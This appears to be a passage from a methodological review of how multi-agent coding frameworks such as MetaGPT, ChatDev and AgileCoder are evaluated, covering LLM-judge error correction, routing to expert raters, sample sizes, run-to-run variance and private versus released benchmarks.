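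The derivation assumes that the team can always find more items to score. But a benchmark with 365 requirements has only those 365 to score, and having experts label 6.5% of them gives only 24 labels. Once the judge has scored every item, the team should spend the rest of the budget on more expert labels.

### Separate error rates for each framework

Lee and colleagues show that their correction can reuse one set of error rates across frameworks of different quality, if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A new framework would then need no new expert labels. PPI does not allow this, because a shift measured on one framework can be wrong for another. The judge in the earlier example scores 11 points too low when 71% of requirements are met and 4 points too high when 20% are.

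Sensitivity and specificity often change too, because frameworks produce different kinds of software. In DevAI, the plain judge without trajectories accepted about 58% of the requirements that MetaGPT had met, 25% of those GPT-Pilot had met and 17% of those OpenHands had met. The next table shows what would have happened if the researchers had labelled only MetaGPT's programs and used the error rates measured on them for all three frameworks. The judge with tools had access to trajectories.

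| Share of requirements met | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 22.1% | 44.8% | 42.9% |
| Plain judge, uncorrected | 19.4% | 12.6% | 11.5% |
| Plain judge, MetaGPT's error rates | 22.1% | 8.4% | 6.2% |
| Judge with tools, uncorrected | 23.5% | 46.4% | 43.4% |
| Judge with tools, MetaGPT's error rates | 22.1% | 51.1% | 47.3% |

The correction works perfectly for MetaGPT but makes the other two frameworks' scores less accurate. With the plain judge, it widens MetaGPT's unwarranted lead. The judge with tools gave uncorrected scores within two points of the panel's, but after the correction its scores for the other two frameworks are four to six points too high.

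Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure on multiple-choice questions, where the right answers are known. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. But with shared error rates and Mistral Large as the judge, the corrected estimate put Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49), which a reader would have taken as decisive. The judge's $J$ was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

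Using separate labels for each model helped, but not enough. The sensitivity and specificity correction then gave an interval more than 100 points wide. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated its lead as 15 points. Fiedler concludes that when $J$ is this low, the researcher should weaken the claim instead of looking for a better formula.

A shared correction can mislead even when the values of $J$ are similar. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied, and the 95% interval for the difference in $J$ included zero. The shared correction still put Gemma behind by 9 points, with an interval that excluded a tie.

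A team therefore needs expert labels from every framework it compares, at least until it has good evidence that the judge has similar error rates on all of them. That evidence also requires labels from each framework, which uses up part of the saving. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity, specificity and $J$ for each system with confidence intervals, along with the number of labels and whether the systems shared them.

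### Sending difficult items to people

In routing, a team sends people the items that are difficult for the automated judges, rather than a random sample. Teams usually route an item when two judges disagree on it or when one judge gives its verdict a low probability.

*Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?* tested both signals on ten tasks that people had already labelled, such as rating code summaries and deciding whether a change fixes a warning. Across the tasks, agreement between models predicted agreement between models and people, with a rank correlation of 0.65. The study suggests that a model can replace one of the human raters on every item if the models' Krippendorff's alpha is above 0.5, and otherwise only on items where the model is confident.

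For the warnings, low agreement between the models was a good signal not to use them. Their alpha was only 0.12 with each other and 0.15 with people, while two people had an alpha of 0.80. The signal failed on whether a summary was concise, where the models' alpha was 0.74 with each other but only 0.21 with people. People hardly agreed among themselves on that question either (0.24), so there may have been no stable human standard for the models to match.

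The study measured GPT-4's confidence on each item by the probability it assigned to its own answer. On the warnings, GPT-4 could replace one of the two raters on the half of the items where it was most confident without a statistically significant change in agreement. Across the ten tasks, replacing one rater saved 9% to 33% of the total human effort. The study advises against replacing all the raters because, on most tasks, even GPT-4's most confident answers sometimes contradicted the human majority. Its threshold of 0.5 may not suit whole applications, since the study covered short pieces of code and text.

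*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that a large panel of judges may be worth only a few independent votes because judges share errors. By the formula for correlated labels above, 32 judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two independent ones. Judges that see different evidence, such as one that reads the code and one that operates the app, are more likely to disagree when something is wrong.

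Sending experts only the disputed items improves the verdicts on those items, but the overall score can still be biased because nobody checks the mistakes that the judges share. Having experts also check a random sample of the undisputed items solves this. In this invented example, two judges assess 1,000 requirements, and experts check every disputed requirement and a random tenth of the others.

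| Judges' verdicts | Requirements | Checked by experts | Met, according to experts | Estimated total met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both "met" | 500 | 50 | 44 | 440 |
| Both "not met" | 350 | 35 | 2 | 20 |
| Disagree | 150 | 150 | 70 | 70 |

An estimated 530 of the 1,000 requirements were met, or 53%. If the experts had checked only the disputed items, the team would have counted all 500 in the top row as met and reported 57%. The 235 expert verdicts would cost about $1,860 at $7.90 each, compared with $7,900 for all 1,000.

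Angelopoulos and colleagues make this gradual. In their method, an item's chance of going to the expensive rater rises with the square root of the judge's expected squared error, and the most uncertain items always go. If the judge's probabilities are accurate, an item it rates 50% likely to pass is about 2.3 times as likely to go to the expensive rater as one it rates 95% likely. Every item has some chance of being checked, and checked items that had a low chance get more weight in the calculation, just as each sampled requirement in the table stands for ten.

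In one test, the expensive rater was itself a model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one was a small model trained to predict its verdicts. This method matched the precision of using the expensive rater alone with about 40% of the budget. On a question-answering task with human labels, choosing items by uncertainty was only slightly better than choosing them at random, because the cheap model's uncertainty varied little between items.

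Kim also finds modest gains from routing. Suppose a judge predicts expert ratings well on half of the items ($R^2$ of 0.8) and poorly on the other half (0.3). With 1,000 judge ratings available, matching the precision of 200 expert ratings takes at least 94 expert ratings, 33 on the easy half and 61 on the hard half. A plain random sample would need about 101. Random sampling is therefore a sensible default for estimating a score. Routing is more valuable when individual verdicts matter, for example when a developer must decide which features to repair.

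### Spending a fixed budget on a small benchmark

On a benchmark the size of DevAI, one expert can rate everything. At $100 an hour this costs $1,933, and running an existing automated judge on the same 1,095 requirements adds $31. If the expert and the judge each err independently on a little over 10% of requirements, they will disagree on about 20%, or 219. Two more experts could rate those 219 for about $770, and a random tenth of the rest for another $310.

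The total is about $3,050, roughly a third of the full panel's $8,650. In practice it would be somewhat higher, because the extra experts would have to open many programs to check only one or two requirements in each. The saving depends on already having a judge. Spending 80 hours to build one would add $8,000, making the full panel cheaper.

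## Comparing frameworks on small private benchmarks

In 2023 and 2024, three teams published comparisons of multi-agent frameworks, and each ranked its own framework first. Hong and colleagues gave MetaGPT 3.75 out of 4 for "executability" and ChatDev 2.25. Qian and colleagues reported an executability of 0.88 for ChatDev and 0.41 for MetaGPT. Nguyen and colleagues reported 57.79% for AgileCoder, 32.79% for ChatDev and 7.73% for MetaGPT.

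Each team used tasks that it had collected itself, and "executability" meant something different in each study.

| | SoftwareDev (MetaGPT) | SRDD (ChatDev) | ProjectDev (AgileCoder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the comparison | 7 of 70 | 1,200 | 14 |
| "Executability" | Grade from 1 to 4 | Share of programs that compile and run | Share of requirements met |
| Who or what judged it | People | Automated check | Developers |
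| MetaGPT | 3.75 | 41% | 7.73% |
| ChatDev | 2.25 | 88% | 32.79% |
| AgileCoder | – | – | 57.79% |

A game that starts but meets a third of its requirements would get a 2 in the first study, count as a full success in the second and score 33% in the third. These different scoring methods explain why the numbers differ so much, but not why MetaGPT beat ChatDev in one study and lost to it in the others.

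### Repairs before the rating

Hong and colleagues also published a rating for each of the seven tasks. MetaGPT received a 3 for a Flappy Bird game and a 4 for everything else. ChatDev received one 4, one 3, three 2s and two 1s. These ratings average 3.86 for MetaGPT and 2.14 for ChatDev, but the main comparison reports 3.75 and 2.25. Seven whole-number ratings cannot average 3.75, because they would have to add up to 26.25. The smallest number of ratings that fits all the executability averages in the main comparison is 12, so those averages probably include extra runs or raters. The difference is too small to affect the ranking, but the paper does not explain it, so readers cannot reconstruct the headline result.

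How raters handle broken programs matters more. Hong and colleagues counted how often a person had to correct the code, usually by changing up to three lines at a time. MetaGPT's programs needed 0.83 corrections on average and ChatDev's needed 2.5. In separate results for a version of MetaGPT that did not run and debug its own code, the snake and brick breaker games each needed a correction for a type error. Both still received a 4, the grade for flawless code, so the raters seem to have graded the programs after repairing them.

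The other two teams gave no credit for code that worked only after a repair, so a program with one missing import could earn a 4 in the first study and nothing in the other two. However, this scoring difference does not explain why ChatDev's programs needed so many corrections in the first study when 88% ran directly in the second.

### The same seven tasks with a different result

Nguyen and colleagues took eight of their 14 tasks from prompts printed in the MetaGPT study, with a few edits such as asking for Flappy Bird in Python instead of JavaScript. The eight include all seven tasks from MetaGPT's comparison with ChatDev, on which MetaGPT's developers had given it nearly full marks. In Nguyen and colleagues' evaluation, MetaGPT met 7.73% of requirements across the 14 tasks, so it can have met at most 15.5% on those seven, even if it met none on the others.

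Part of the drop comes from the underlying model. AgileCoder's comparison used GPT-3.5. In MetaGPT's main results, each program took about nine minutes to generate, which matches its GPT-4 runs rather than its 75-second GPT-3.5 runs. When Hong and colleagues tested MetaGPT with different models on five tasks, it scored 3.8 with GPT-4, 2.8 with GPT-3.5 and 1.4 with Deepseek Coder 33B. This 2.4-point range is larger than the 1.5-point gap between MetaGPT and ChatDev in the main comparison.

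Much of the remaining drop seems to come from programs that did not start. Nguyen and colleagues ran each framework three times on every task, which gives 42 programs per framework. They recorded 32 errors for MetaGPT, six for ChatDev and none for AgileCoder. If each error was one program that failed to start, the ten MetaGPT programs that started met about 32% of their requirements on average, and the 36 ChatDev programs met about 38%. The two frameworks would then score fairly close to each other when their programs ran, although MetaGPT's ten may have been for the easier tasks.

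A program can fail to start because the framework designed it badly or because the framework has poor tools. Zeng and colleagues tried ChatDev and MetaGPT and found that neither could freely run shell commands to set up its environment, which severely limited both on complex tasks. An evaluator who installs an old version or leaves out a library can cause the same failure.

Each team's measure also suited its own framework. ChatDev's testing phase, which runs the program and repairs errors, raised the share of working programs from 81% to 88%. AgileCoder has a product manager agent that expands a short request into a list of tasks and acceptance criteria, which should help on a benchmark that gives marks for unrequested features. This fit need not be deliberate, since a team naturally measures what it has been trying to improve. But it means a framework's lead in its own developers' study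 may not carry over to another measure.

None of the three papers states how many people rated the software, so readers cannot judge how much the results depend on one rater's standards.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

With seven tasks, a single rating that falls from 4 to 1 lowers the average by $3/7$, or 0.43. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain MetaGPT's lead over ChatDev in MetaGPT's own study. MetaGPT scored higher on six tasks and tied on the seventh, with an average gap of 1.71 points (95% confidence interval about 0.7 to 2.7). The contradiction between the studies therefore probably comes more from how the teams ran and rated the frameworks than from chance.

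The choice of tasks can still skew the results. Five of the seven were games, although the full collection also covers areas such as image processing and data visualisation. MetaGPT without its debugging step averaged 3.67 in the main comparison but 3.36 across all 70 tasks.

Small samples become a much bigger problem when the systems are closer. Suppose each task is simply a pass or a fail, and two systems have true success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each system needs about this many independent tasks:

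$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

For success rates of 45% and 55%, the formula gives about 390 tasks. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed. The next table uses the same formula to show the smallest difference that benchmarks of various sizes could reliably detect, for success rates near 50%. DevEval and ProjectEval are the benchmarks mentioned earlier that supply part of the code design.

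| Benchmark | Tasks | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| SoftwareDev, the seven rated tasks | 7 | 60 points |
| ProjectDev | 14 | 47 points |
| ProjectEval | 20 | 41 points |
| DevEval | 22 | 39 points |
| E2EDevBench | 50 | 27 points |
| Vibe Code Bench, test set | 50 | 27 points |
| SRDD | 1,200 | 6 points |

The first few rows are rough estimates because the formula works poorly for very small samples. Partial credit makes real benchmarks somewhat more precise than the table suggests. In Vibe Code Bench, where an app can pass some workflows and fail others, the top two models' scores had standard deviations of 31 and 33 points across apps, compared with 50 points for a pass-or-fail score near 50%. With the smaller spread, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 160 tasks instead of 390, which is still three times the size of the benchmark's test set.

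### Comparing scores task by task

The top two models on Vibe Code Bench show how uncertain a ranking on 50 tasks can be. Tran and colleagues report 61.77% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 57.57% for Claude Opus 4.6, with standard errors of 4.71 and 4.37. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{4.71^2+4.37^2} \approx 6.4$$

The difference of 4.2 points would then have a 95% confidence interval from about -8 to 17, so either model could be better. Even the fifth-placed model, with 51.48%, would not be clearly behind the first, though the sixth, with 37.91%, would be.

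But the two models attempted the same tasks, so their scores are not independent. A hard task lowers both. Subtracting one model's score from the other's on each task, and then averaging the differences, removes the part of the variation that they share. If $r$ is the correlation between the two models' scores across tasks, the standard error becomes

$$\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2-2rs_1s_2}$$

Tran and colleagues divide the tasks into 23 easy, 19 medium and 8 hard ones. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 82%, 58% and 13% on these groups, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73%, 54% and 21%. The differences in difficulty alone would produce a correlation of about 0.43 between the two models' scores. Accounting for this correlation lowers the standard error of the difference between the models from 6.4 to 4.9 points, and the number of tasks needed to detect a 10-point difference from about 160 to about 90. The results still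 don't settle which model is better, because GPT-5.3-Codex's overall lead of 4.2 points would be statistically significant only if the correlation were at least about 0.89.

Pairing scores by task requires no extra data when every system attempts the same tasks, but readers can do it only if the researchers publish each system's score on each task, not just averages with standard errors.

### Generating the software again

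A framework can produce a good program on one run and a broken one on the next. To measure this variation, Tran and colleagues had three models build apps from the same six specifications five times, and scored each app once. They compared the results with those for the fixed set of apps described earlier, which was scored five times.

The reported share of variance from rebuilding the apps was 92.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 92.1% for GPT-5.2 and 73.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Rescoring the same apps accounted for the rest. The rebuilding shares are too high because each rebuilt app also got a new score, so the variance measured across rebuilds includes some scoring variance. Subtracting it leaves about 92%, 91% and 64%.

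For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the fixed set of apps averaged 37.6%, while the five new sets averaged 19.4%. Unless something else changed between the two measurements, a team that generated only the first set would have reported almost twice the model's typical score, and having more people rate that set would have confirmed the high score.

Zeng and colleagues found similar variation in individual requirements. They ran each of their systems three times with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their best system met 796 requirements in all three runs and another 526 in only one.

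Repeating each task reduces this noise, but adding new tasks usually helps more. With $n$ tasks and $k$ runs of each, the standard error of a system's average score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{task}}^2+\sigma_{\text{run}}^2/k}{n}}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{task}}$ is the standard deviation between tasks and $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation between runs of the same task. Suppose these are 25 and 20 points. AgileCoder's design of 14 tasks with three runs each would then have a standard error of 7.4 points. Using the same 42 programs for 42 different tasks would reduce it to 4.9. The raters would have the same number of programs to judge, but someone would have to write 28 more tasks.

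### Building every workflow on the same tools

Frameworks differ in both their tools and how they divide the work, so comparing finished frameworks cannot show which of these caused a difference in results. Zeng and colleagues addressed this by building three workflows on SWE-Agent, an open-source coding agent. The first used a single agent, the second a developer followed by a tester, and the third a designer, a developer and a tester. All three had the same tools and a limit of 200 steps. The table shows the share of requirements each workflow met on E2EDevBench's 50 projects.

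| Workflow | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 48.46% | 42.97% |
| Developer and tester | 45.47% | 53.50% |
| Designer, developer and tester | 22.63% | 32.79% |

The single agent did best with Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the developer and tester did best with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a study that used only one of these models could have favoured either workflow. The 3-point difference with Flash could easily be chance.

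Adding a designer lowered the score by more than 20 points with either model. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the developer agent treated the design as authoritative and copied its mistakes, although it could also read the original requirements. MetaGPT's developers, by contrast, had reported that adding a product manager, an architect and a project manager to a lone engineer agent raised the score from 1.0 to 4.0 out of 4. But their experiment covered only two tasks, so a single program could move the average by 1.5 points.

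Testing workflows with the same tools makes the comparison fairer, but the results do not rank MetaGPT or ChatDev themselves. Zeng and colleagues simplified the collaboration so that each agent finished its part and handed it to the next, whereas MetaGPT's agents exchange documents through a shared pool and ChatDev's discuss the work in pairs. Someone choosing a framework to install also gets its tools, so it makes sense for them to compare the frameworks as their developers distribute them.

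### Reruns by other teams

*E2EDev* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) ran several existing frameworks on a new benchmark of 46 web applications based on popular open-source projects. The benchmark has 244 requirements and 703 tests that operate the app as a user would. A requirement counts as met only if all of its tests pass. Every framework ran with the same six models, three times each. The paper's table also includes a plain model prompted with the task, without any framework.

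| Model | Plain model | GPT-Engineer | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.7% | 53.8% | 44.7% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 50.8% | 42.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.8% | 42.1% | 33.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-Max | 43.3% | 49.6% | 43.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen-70B | 35.8% | 42.1% | 43.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-7B | 22.4% | 24.0% | 11.0% | 0.0% |

ChatDev beat MetaGPT with every model, as it had in the study by its developers, Qian and colleagues. But GPT-Engineer, a single-agent system, beat ChatDev with five of the six models, although people in that earlier study had preferred ChatDev's programs to GPT-Engineer's about 90% of the time. The plain model also beat ChatDev in four of the six cases. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the plain model cost $0.015 per project and ChatDev cost $0.174.

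ChatDev's scores varied by no more than about 3 points between runs on the same 46 projects, but using a different set of projects could change them by more.

MetaGPT's scores are too low to be explained by weak programming. With GPT-4o, it met none of the requirements here, but the expert panel in the DevAI study judged that it met 22% of the requirements there with the same model. The tests in *E2EDev* find buttons and input fields by fixed identifiers, which the generated app has to use. MetaGPT's agents may have lost those identifiers while passing documents to each other, in which case the tests would fail even on a working app. Opening a few of the programs by hand would show whether this happened.

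Some 2026 studies still rely on small-scale human ratings for part of their evidence. *TraceDev* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a framework that tracks which part of the code implements each requirement. It compared the framework with ChatDev and MetaGPT on 125 use cases (structured descriptions of how someone uses a system) from the tourism system eTour and the education system SMOS. Three developers graded the programs for 20 of the use cases on a 1-to-4 scale like MetaGPT's.

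| System and model | TraceDev | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| eTour, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 2.80 | 2.26 |
| SMOS, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.66 | 2.46 | 2.26 |
| eTour, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.63 | 2.90 | 2.46 |
| SMOS, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.66 | 2.60 | 2.03 |

The developers' agreement was very high (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.940), but high agreement is easier to reach when one framework is far better than the others. It also does not make up for having only ten use cases in each row. In the second row, ChatDev's lead over MetaGPT would disappear if all three developers graded one ChatDev program two points lower.

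TraceDev also ranked first in every setting on the automated tests, which covered all 125 use cases. The test results did not always match the developers' ranking of the other two frameworks. On eTour with DeepSeek-V3.2, MetaGPT passed 20.0% of the tests and ChatDev 16.5%, although the developers had graded ChatDev higher.

ChatDev received better human ratings than MetaGPT in the AgileCoder and TraceDev studies, and Liu and colleagues also found it ahead. The AgileCoder and TraceDev teams had a reason to want their own frameworks to win, but no obvious reason to favour ChatDev over MetaGPT. These results are therefore better evidence of how the two compare than ChatDev's or MetaGPT's own study. They could still share a bias if MetaGPT is harder than ChatDev for outsiders to set up.

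### Private tasks and released programs

The main argument for keeping tasks private is that models may otherwise learn the answers in training, as GPT-5.2 did with the Django parameter mentioned earlier. Privacy also stops developers of other frameworks from tuning their prompts to the tasks.

The argument about training data is weaker for comparing frameworks than for comparing models. If every framework runs on the same model, they all have access to the same memorized data, although some may make better use of it. A private benchmark also does not stop the team that owns it from tuning to it. If that team develops one of the frameworks, privacy gives it an advantage over the other developers, who cannot check the result.

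Sources also disagree about which of the three early benchmarks were public. Nguyen and colleagues wrote that neither SoftwareDev nor SRDD was available, but the ChatDev study links to its code and data, and by 2025 other researchers were using SRDD. Liu and colleagues still list SoftwareDev as private. The MetaGPT study prints 11 of the benchmark's 70 prompts, which allowed AgileCoder's developers to reuse some of them. They printed all 14 of their own tasks with the full lists of requirements, so others can at least apply the same criteria to new programs.

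One remedy is to have a third party keep the tasks and run the comparison. Most of Vibe Code Bench's authors work at Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, and the benchmark's published scores come from 50 held-out tasks. Using a third party removes the conflict of interest that arises when developers score their own systems. It does not keep the tasks completely secret, because a company that serves a model through its own API receives each specification when the benchmark calls the model.

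Another is to keep adding new tasks. Zeng and colleagues took ten projects from each quarter between early 2024 and early 2025. The models they tested had a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, and the systems met about 42% of requirements on the newest projects and 40% on those from 2024. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the models had not simply memorised the projects. But with only ten projects in the newest group, the comparison could miss a fairly large effect. If scores vary between projects as much as they do in Vibe Code Bench, the standard error of the difference is about 11 points. Models released since then may also have trained on all 50 projects.

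Releasing the generated programs lets others rate them again, which is much cheaper than rerunning the frameworks and avoids variation between runs. Tran and colleagues published the apps and records of how the models built them. If the same material had been published for all three of MetaGPT, ChatDev and AgileCoder, one panel could have rated every program by the same rules, with and without repairs.

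Releasing programs conflicts with keeping tasks private, because a finished app reveals much of its specification. A benchmark team could avoid this by keeping each batch of tasks private until a new batch replaces it. The team would then publish the old specifications, the programs, the individual ratings and the exact version of each framework and model.
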